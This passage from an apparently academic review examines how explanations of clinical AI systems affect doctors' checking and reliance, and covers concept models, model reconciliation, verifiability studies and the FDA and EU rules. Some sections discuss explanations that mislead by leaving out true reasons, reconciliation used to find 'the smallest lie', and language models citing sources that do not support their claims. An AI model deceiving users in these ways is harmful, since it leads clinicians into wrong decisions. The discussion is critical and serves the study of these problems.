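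Marking the parts of an image that the model should ignore would work well for a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. It works less well for ink on a mole, because the ink may cover skin that is relevant to the diagnosis, and it cannot isolate a cue to the patient's age that is spread through the lungs. Someone also has to mark the images, though perhaps not many of them. In a simpler experiment with tiny coloured images, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to change which rule the network learned, provided that every training step included some of them.

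When nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks and let an expert choose among them. Each network is penalised for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used most. On the digit images, the second network ignored the squares, but some later ones used them again.

The penalty covers only small changes to marked features near the training examples, so a network can still rely on an unmarked feature that carries the same information. Training against one kind of heatmap also makes that heatmap less useful as a later check, because the training directly reduces how strongly it highlights the marked features. The developer should therefore change the X-rays themselves to test whether the network still relies on the tag.

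### Deciding through clinical concepts

Another way to control a model's reasons is to design the model to use chosen concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts. The first estimates a set of named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was the severity of osteoarthritis. A doctor who sees that the first part has missed a bone spur can correct it, and the second part then recalculates the severity. This design addresses unfamiliar terms and some artefacts, because the model has to base its answer on concepts that doctors use.

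The model's answer can still depend on information other than the named concepts. The first part usually passes on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that these probabilities can carry information beyond the concept itself. For instance, the first part might give bone spurs a probability of 0.81 on films from one hospital and 0.84 on films from another, and the second part could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same problem with highlighted words, whose positions can encode an answer.

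A concept can also depend on an artefact. If most training images of a collapsed lung contain a chest drain, the first part of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts, may learn to report "collapsed lung" when it detects a drain. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used heatmaps to examine what the concepts responded to and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A developer should therefore test each concept separately, with the same experiments used to test a whole model.

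### Answering "why this and not what I expected?"

When the model is sound but its reasons are hard to recognise, the developer can change the explanation instead of the model. Sometimes better wording is enough, such as replacing "urea 0" with "urea not tested". But rewording can easily add information that isn't in the model's data. "A colleague was worried at 3 a.m." is easier to accept than "blood test ordered at 3 a.m.", but the data include only the time of the order, not the reason for it. On a ward that draws blood at 3 a.m. every night, the first wording would be false. An interface could instead show the time of the order alongside the ward's routine blood-draw times.

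Other changes alter the question that the explanation answers. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed social science research and concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Explanations that answer this are called contrastive. The table applies the idea to the deterioration score, with an alert threshold of 50%. The second column of numbers is for a doctor who noticed the breathing rate and the lactate but did not consider when the blood test was ordered. The third is for another patient on the ward.

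| Term | This patient | What the doctor expected | Patient in the next bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -2.0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Breathing rate | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Lactate | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Blood test ordered at 3 a.m. | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Total | 0.3 | -0.5 | -1.2 |
| Risk | 57% | 38% | 23% |

The doctor expected no alert. The totals differ by 0.8, all of it from one term, so the answer can be short. The breathing rate and lactate leave the risk at 38%, and the blood test at 3 a.m. raises it to 57%. If the doctor asks why this patient set off an alert and the one in the next bed did not, the answer is different but equally faithful. The two patients' totals differ by 1.5, of which breathing contributes 0.7 and the blood test 0.8. Lactate is a large part of the full list, but this answer leaves it out because it is the same for both patients.

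To give the first answer, the system needs both the doctor's expectation and the reasons for it. The expectation of no alert is not enough on its own, because removing any one of the three positive factors would cancel the alert. An interface could first ask for the doctor's own estimate and main reasons, though this would take some time. If the system infers the wrong reasons, its answer won't address the doctor's question.

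### Misleading by leaving out true reasons

Contrastive answers and lists that stop after the top few entries are short because they omit most of the factors behind a prediction. Suppose the designers of the deterioration score hide the 3 a.m. entry because they think doctors dislike it, and display only the breathing rate and lactate. Both entries are correct, and doctors would find them convincing. But with the baseline they add up to only -0.4, or a risk of 40%, which is below the threshold. The doctor would believe that the patient's physiology triggered the alert, when those two factors are not enough to do so.

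Designers can use the same sum to check whether the model gives the same answer with only the displayed factors. In this case, no two of the three positive factors are enough to produce that answer, so an accurate list needs all three.

In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the same job and a smaller loan would together have led to approval. This is true, but the bank deliberately withholds a much shorter explanation that is also true, which is that the model would have approved the same application from a man. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), by Weina Jin and colleagues, cites an experiment on such omissions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave 47 law students explanations that hid the unfair features behind a model for bail decisions, and the students trusted the model more. Explanations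 that hide such features can still score well on faithfulness, because those scores measure how closely an explanation matches the model's outputs overall.

### Model reconciliation

Sometimes the system is right and the user lacks a fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this case, originally developed for robots and other systems that plan a series of actions. Such a system has a model of the situation, which includes the facts, the goal, what each action does and the resources it takes. It also has an estimate of the user's model. When the user objects to the recommended plan because another plan looks better in the user's model, the method finds the smallest set of facts that would make the recommended plan look at least as good as any other.

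Let S be the system's picture, U the user's picture and π the recommended plan. C(π, S) is the cost of the plan in S, and C*(S) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal there. In a conflict, the plan is the best one for the system but not for the user:

C(π, S) = C*(S), but C(π, U) > C*(U)

An explanation E is a set of changes to U, each of which brings it into line with S on one point. It is complete if the plan is the best one in the corrected picture:

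C(π, U + E) = C*(U + E)

The method searches for the complete explanation with the fewest changes. In an invented example, a system recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, using penalties to represent side effects and departures from the usual choice.

| Antibiotic | Cost | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 1 | Penicillin allergy |
| Clarithromycin | 2 | Simvastatin, a cholesterol drug with which it interacts, or an empty pharmacy shelf |
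| Doxycycline | 3 | None of these |

The system has records that the patient is allergic to penicillin and takes simvastatin, and that clarithromycin is in stock. It recommends doxycycline. The doctor doesn't know about the allergy or the simvastatin, believes the pharmacy has run out of clarithromycin, and expects amoxicillin. The smallest complete explanation is the allergy, because once the doctor knows about it, doxycycline is the best remaining choice given the doctor's other beliefs.

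That agreement may not last, because doxycycline will look wrong again if a pharmacist mentions that clarithromycin is back in stock. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define monotonic explanations, which no further fact from the system's model can invalidate. The smallest one here consists of the allergy and the simvastatin. It is longer, but it will still hold if clarithromycin is back in stock.

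The method depends on knowing the user's picture, and later work tries to reduce that dependence. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, either look for explanations that work for every picture the user might have or let the system ask questions first. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, replace the single message with a conversation in which the user can make arguments. The conversation is still meant to help the user understand the system's decision.

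That aim is a problem when the user's view was already correct, because every change in the formal definition moves the user's view towards the system's. Suppose a clerk entered the allergy in the wrong patient's record. The system would give the doctor the same explanation, the doctor would give up a correct prescription, and the explanation would count as a complete success under the definition. The asthma model could do similar damage on a larger scale if doctors learned from its explanations the true statistic that produced its wrong conclusion.

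The smallest explanation is also a good guide to what the doctor should check. Without the allergy entry, the system would recommend amoxicillin too. The whole disagreement depends on that entry, so an interface should show its source and date and let the doctor correct it. When a disagreement depends on something nobody can check at the bedside, such as a statistical association, a developer has to establish whether the doctor or the system is right before using the system to persuade anyone.

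Reconciliation can also be misused. If the search is allowed to include false facts, it will find the smallest lie that makes the recommendation look best. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people to judge such cases and discussed what doctors may conceal from patients.

### Should plausibility be a goal?

Many researchers judge an explanation partly by its plausibility, meaning how well it agrees with what people expect. Jin and her colleagues cite a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that measured the quality of a new explanation method used plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. For heatmaps, researchers usually score plausibility by the overlap between the highlighted region and the region an expert would mark.

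*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible before it can be intelligible to people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes plausibility among the properties an explanation should have because it helps people accept and interpret what they see. Meske and colleagues want reasons that fit a practitioner's professional knowledge. The best argument for this in a hospital is that a doctor with a minute to spare can check "falling blood pressure" against the patient, but can do little with a reason that has no connection to medicine.

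Plausibility becomes a problem when it is used to score explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the human knowledge behind the score is independent of the model. If a model relies on a hospital's tag on an image, a heatmap that wrongly marks the lungs will score better than one that correctly marks the tag.

Jin and colleagues go further and argue against plausibility even for explanations that are reasonably faithful. Their first point is that an explanation can be understood without being plausible. Their example is a model that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heatmap over the flower is puzzling by itself, but with the word "flower" beside it, anyone can understand the model's reason and see that it is a bad one, so the explanation is still not plausible.

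They also argue that an explanation's plausibility is no evidence of its faithfulness. For a given explanation, plausibility depends only on what people think of it, and faithfulness only on the model. This is correct, but it doesn't prove their conclusion, because the two could still be correlated across many models, for example if most models used the same features as doctors. A hospital couldn't rely on that correlation, though, because the models it most needs to catch are the exceptions.

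In their main argument, Jin and colleagues prove that a person and an AI together cannot outperform the better of the two if the plausibility of the AI's explanations is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and the doctor accepts 70% of the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. Together they are right in 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% = 83.5% of cases. More persuasive explanations would increase acceptance, but could raise this figure to 85% at most. Now suppose the doctor accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, and is still right in 80% of the cases in which they reject it. Together they are then right in 90.5% of cases, better than either alone. The proof assumes that plausibility alone determines whether people accept advice, so a doctor who also considers how sure they are of their own answer might do better than the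 proof's limit.

Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to accept an AI's answer when its explanation seems plausible to them. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons each grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans with an AI's help and rate from 0 to 10 how well its heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the surgeon's final answer agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it did not. The researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each scan, but a surgeon who already agreed with the AI would probably also rate its heatmap highly, so the difference does not show how many surgeons the heatmaps persuaded.

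In a separate analysis of 16 heatmap methods, those with the most plausible heatmaps also produced the most misleading ones, meaning plausible heatmaps for wrong answers. This is partly true by definition, because a method that makes every heatmap more plausible will do so for wrong answers too. The researchers make the same point. In an earlier study of two kinds of medical scan, they had found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

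The dispute is easier to settle if we separate changing the model from changing only the explanation method, as Jin and colleagues themselves do. Training a model to use the features that experts use, as Ross and colleagues do with their penalty, can improve the model, and its explanations become more plausible because it now relies on different features. Choosing or tuning only the explanation method for plausibility makes the explanations look better without changing how the model reaches its predictions. So a developer can reasonably want a model to rely on plausible features, but should not choose explanations because they look plausible.

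Within that limit, the two aims can be combined, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) recommends designing for both. Jacovi and Goldberg call the combination aligned faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes the model correctly and the meaning people naturally read into it is also true. Jin and colleagues would still measure plausibility, but they want explanations to look convincing when the AI is right and odd when it is wrong. The 16 heatmap methods fell short of this, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the answer.

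For the deterioration score, a designer can choose the wording and the contrast that suit the doctor, and can describe the ward's blood-test routine next to the 3 a.m. entry. The entry should stay on the list as long as the score uses it.

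## Giving users the means to check the advice

A doctor can read a faithful, clearly worded explanation of an alert and still not know whether the alert is right. The list for the invented deterioration score shows how the score reached 57%, but not whether the patient is getting worse. To catch a wrong output, a user needs evidence from outside the system, such as an examination or the original scan, and enough time to look at it. Users also benefit from knowing how uncertain the system is about this patient and in which kinds of cases it tends to fail.

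### When a check is worth the effort

People accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. A simulated AI told each of 340 people which exit to take, and it was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Half the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would notice the mistake.

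The drawn route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. People over-relied more when the route was written as directions ("left, left, up") than when it was drawn, and about as much as with no explanation. In another experiment, a larger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

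In an invented example of how time and errors interact, a doctor needs 10 minutes to work out a case alone, the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor would spend 40 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. For simplicity, the doctor's own work and checks are always right.

| What the doctor does | If a check takes 8 minutes | If a check takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | 4 |
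| Ignores the advice and works alone | 10 | 10 |
| Checks the advice, and works alone if it is wrong | 8 + 0.10 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 2 |

The eight-minute check is quicker than working alone, but the doctor does better on average by accepting the advice unchecked than by doing either. A check therefore has to be quick relative to both the work it replaces and the risk of simply agreeing. In this example, it has to take less than 0.10 × (40 − 10), or 3 minutes. If the system were wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit would fall to 36 seconds, so users have less reason to check a more accurate system. At the original 10% error rate, the eight-minute check would be worthwhile if the doctor would spend 400 minutes, rather than 40, to avoid the mistake.

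*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld use the effort of checking to explain why experiments on explanations have produced mixed results. Their model case is a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check, like a maze or a large sudoku. Most explanations in the literature instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review.

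Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three a recommendation with a confidence score did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. None of the five successes came from medicine, and the one clinical result, on sepsis treatment, was among the failures.

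Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though they accept that it helps developers find faults. This is a little too strong, because a faithful heatmap showing that a model relied on a hospital's tag in the image gives a radiologist good reason to disregard the output, an exception they acknowledge. But they are right that when a faithful explanation lists sensible factors, the user still has most of the checking to do.

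Medical explanations usually allow a partial check. The Danish psychologists described earlier could confirm within seconds that a patient had reported a phobia, but it was harder to judge whether the recommended treatment suited that patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that automation bias increases when an output is harder to corroborate. Designers could therefore ask how long a clinician would need to discover that a particular output is wrong.

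### When an explanation replaces checking

An explanation can also reduce how much people check the advice themselves. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, observed 16 people at a German hospital (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). A prototype suggested six changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with short explanations ("reduction of overstaffing") and once without, in varying order, while wearing eye-tracking glasses.

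With explanations, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the advice (a median of 23.7% instead of 18.8%) and a smaller share on the shift plan (63.5% instead of 71.2%). They accepted almost as many of the six suggestions without explanations (4.44) as with them (4.50), and felt equally confident. In interviews, most of those who had engaged with the explanations called them useful. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and served as reassurance.

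The gaze data fit that account but do not prove it. Reading extra text takes time, which by itself raises the share of time spent on the advice. Average time on the shift plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times. They also did not measure whether participants accepted bad suggestions, so nobody knows whether the lost attention did harm. After reading "reduction of overstaffing", a planner might need less time with the plan because the planner already knows what to look for.

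A fact-checking study by Warren, Sun and colleagues, part of Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also found that participants who could open the evidence behind an AI's verdict did so less often when the AI gave a written explanation. They returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time if people can recognize bad explanations, but a bad explanation often looks sound when it is fluently written.

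### Asking for a first judgement

If people stop thinking once they see an answer, designers can delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

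The 199 participants were members of the public, recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how well the participants identified that ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
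| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging by the table's figures, this is because it led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and the AI gave three times as much good advice as bad. When the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% with immediate advice.

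Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. If these rates stayed the same and the AI erred in only 10% of cases, about 66% of decisions would be correct with immediate advice and about 63% with forcing. A hospital might still prefer forcing if following bad advice is much more dangerous than ignoring good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that asking for a first judgement is better than a simple delay.

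People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so designers who rely on satisfaction surveys could easily choose the wrong interface. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly improved answers when the AI was wrong, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Recording a judgement before seeing the system's advice suits a radiologist who is already looking at a scan. It cannot work in the same way for a deterioration alert, because the alert itself reveals that the system predicts deterioration. The system could still withhold the probability and the factors behind it until the doctor has recorded a quick impression of the patient.

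### Asking doctors whether the AI is right

A more direct prompt is to ask users whether they believe the advice. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read the histories of 20 real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the AI's list in exactly half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis.

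Physicians who answered the question did no better than the others. They named the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

Physicians who were asked whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list said yes in 87 of 100 judgements when it was there, but noticed its absence in only 36 of 100 when it was missing. They missed so many absences largely because they said yes about three-quarters of the time. At the end, their median estimate of the AI's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 45% among physicians who had not been asked the question. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the question made physicians more sceptical.

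Physicians who judged the list correctly also diagnosed more patients correctly, 54.5% compared with 20.8%. Sakamoto and colleagues take this to suggest that better calibration would improve diagnosis. But correct diagnosis could equally be what improves calibration, since a physician who has worked out the diagnosis can look for it on the list. A physician who hasn't worked it out has no easy way to tell whether it is missing. Following the prompt took as much work as solving the case, and the physicians were given nothing to check the list with.

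### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to cognitive forcing because the system still presents a case for one answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it without giving a recommendation.

In one example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then shows the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's place on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then request the evidence for and against melanoma.

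Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. Rudolph studied trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation does little to help users find such evidence, because it presents reasons for the system's own answer.

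*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework (2024)* tested the proposal and found no improvement in decisions. Participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues had found better decisions with a similar design, so the question remains open. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice? (2025)*, a clinical case study that favours Miller's approach, acknowledges that the approach takes more mental effort and suits decisions that people have time to consider.

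Trauma teams have very little time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend (2025)* describes an online experiment in which 35 American clinicians listened to reports on injured patients and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They sometimes had no AI support, sometimes a display that organised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and sometimes the same display plus a recommendation.

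The display alone did not significantly improve decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). With the recommendation, they were 1.80 times as high (1.21 to 2.70), even though a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation caused the gain. Still, the results give designers a reason to doubt that well-organised evidence is enough in an emergency.

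The clinicians also chose an initial answer before hearing the examination findings in about half of all cases. They changed their initial answer in only 11% of cases. The recommendation appeared only at the end, so most had already made a first judgement without it, which may be why the researchers could not detect any harm from the wrong recommendations.

Experienced clinicians may benefit more from such evidence than beginners. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot (2026)*, screen recordings showed that senior doctors moved along a patient's timeline, inspected individual values and compared old trends with current results. Juniors did this much less. The recordings cover only nine seniors and three juniors, and accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the AI. If larger studies find the same pattern, the clinicians who most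 need to check the advice are the least likely to use the tools for checking it.

Miller's design also depends on the system's choice of options. If the correct diagnosis is among the four that the display leaves in the background, the doctor has to think of it unaided. The Japanese physicians were poor at noticing a missing diagnosis, which suggests that doctors would often fail to do so. A free-text box for entering any hypothesis would be easy to add and would help doctors who already have one in mind.

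### Stated uncertainty

A system can help users decide which advice to check by showing how likely its advice is to be right. Suppose it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases it marks as uncertain include 60 of those errors. A marked case then has a 30% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one a 5% chance. For the doctor in the earlier example, it is worth spending up to 7 minutes checking a marked case, but only up to a minute and a half checking an unmarked one.

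That leaves 40 errors in the cases the doctor has least reason to check. Artefacts are likely to cause some of them. For example, a model that has learned to associate chest drains with collapsed lungs may assign a very high probability to a collapsed lung when the image shows a drain. The display is also useful only if the stated probabilities are accurate, meaning that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. A hospital should check this using data from its own patients.

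Users also have to understand the display, and many of the ward managers and nurses in the scheduling study misread how it showed uncertainty. Besides advising on shifts, the prototype predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. It showed each forecast as a line inside a shaded band, which was wider where the forecast was less certain. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked on which days the forecast was most or least uncertain, many participants pointed to the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, participants averaged 0.31 for the most uncertain days and 0.38 for the least uncertain. They averaged 0.94 when identifying the days on which they needed to act.

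A note on how to read the band did not prevent the mistakes. Participants also felt less confident in their decisions with the band (an average of 3.94 out of 7) than without it (5.00). This drop came from a display that people misread, though lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning spare staff for days on which absences were hard to predict. A display could offer that advice directly.

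Showing uncertainty as a frequency may work better than showing it as a percentage. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this". In the experiment with meals, a percentage next to the AI's less certain suggestions made no significant difference.

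The wider medical literature is just as mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or stated uncertainty. These features improved understanding or diagnostic accuracy in 38 of the 53. In 22, including some of the same studies, the effect depended on the format, and some formats increased mental effort or led users to infer more certainty than the AI's output justified.

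### Links to sources

A link to a source can let users check a claim instead of taking it on trust. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested this with claims about how visitors use a shopping website. Readers could hover over a figure to see the steps that produced it. In one experiment with 90 people, every claim was correct, and readers rated the claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. In another with 90 people, some claims were wrong, and readers rated those as less accurate with links than with computer code or no explanation.

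Ratings moved in the right direction in both experiments, which is rare for explanations. The links showed the calculation itself, so a reader could find the faulty step. Law and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that ordinary web links in chatbot answers increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

Citations help users check medical advice only if the sources support the claims. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested this for several language models. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may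 well do better, but a hospital should measure how often the system it intends to use makes unsupported statements.

An unsupported citation does particular harm when nobody opens it, because it makes the claim look as if somebody had checked it. It therefore matters how long a citation takes to check. If a link opens a 90-page guideline, the doctor has to search for the relevant paragraph, whereas a link to the paragraph itself can be checked in seconds. The same applies to links into the patient's record, such as one to the penicillin allergy in the antibiotic example.

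### Training

Hospitals can also teach users what these systems get wrong. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, which Qazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed about 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

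Half the physicians received the model's six recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group an answer came from. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with altered ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice, so the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large.

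Training therefore did not protect these physicians from wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore it. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial, has the same limit. Physicians in that trial scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. Both groups were trained, so the trial measured the benefit of access to the model.

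*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help doctors more when the doctors also receive training, since earlier trials without it found smaller gains. That comparison is weak because the trials also differed in their doctors, cases and models. A stronger test would randomise doctors to training or no training and give both groups some wrong advice.

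The content of the training probably also matters. The 27 radiologists described earlier saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which is roughly what happens when a hospital introduces a good system with a few successful demonstrations. A course could instead let clinicians practise on the system's actual mistakes and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. General warnings that AI can be wrong leave users to check everything or nothing. Users benefit more from knowing that a score leaves out free-text notes, or that its developers never tested it on children, because a doctor can recognise such cases at once.

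### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so its makers need no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. Software that analyses medical images fails another condition, so it counts as a device however well its recommendations are explained. Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device.

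The FDA reissued its guidance on this test in January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. It recommends that makers describe in plain language the inputs, the logic of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation. It also recommends that they show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. In the FDA's view, a professional who must act at once has too little time for an independent review, so an alert for sudden deterioration would probably not qualify for the exemption.

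The statutory test depends on what the maker intends and discloses, and it does not require a study showing that professionals can use the information provided to spot a wrong recommendation. The FDA can ask for evidence of how software performs, including studies with clinicians, if the software is a device. The safety of exempt software depends on the professional's review, yet the maker does not have to show the FDA that this review works. Strong and colleagues point to an FDA document on transparency whose guiding principles include the performance of the human and the AI together, but those principles are not binding.

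The EU's AI Act instead places duties on makers and users of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that contain AI. Three of its articles relate to explanations.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker | A system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits |
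| 14 | The maker and the hospital | Oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override it |
| 86 | The hospital or other user of the system | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect a person |

Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients and decisions about eligibility for public health services. It does not cover a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) notes that patients may also turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives them a right to information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. That right seldom applies because a clinician usually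 makes the final decision, so the human oversight that protects patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation.

Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, so hospitals should check the published text of the amended Act.

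None of these articles prescribes a test of whether people can use the explanation they receive. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that overseers can interpret the output correctly, but it does not specify how a maker should demonstrate this. Ankolekar argues that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR defines a meaningful explanation, and that the question should change from "Was an explanation provided?" to "Can patients use it?" She suggests checking after a consultation whether patients can say what the system recommended, how confident it was, what its main limits are and what the alternatives were. An equivalent test for clinicians would mix known errors into a set of cases and count how many the clinicians catch in the time they normally have.

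## Measuring trust, reliance and decision quality

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful, because counting the known errors that clinicians catch takes planning. But the answers can be a poor guide to how clinicians used the explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the records. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of five features as the explanation.

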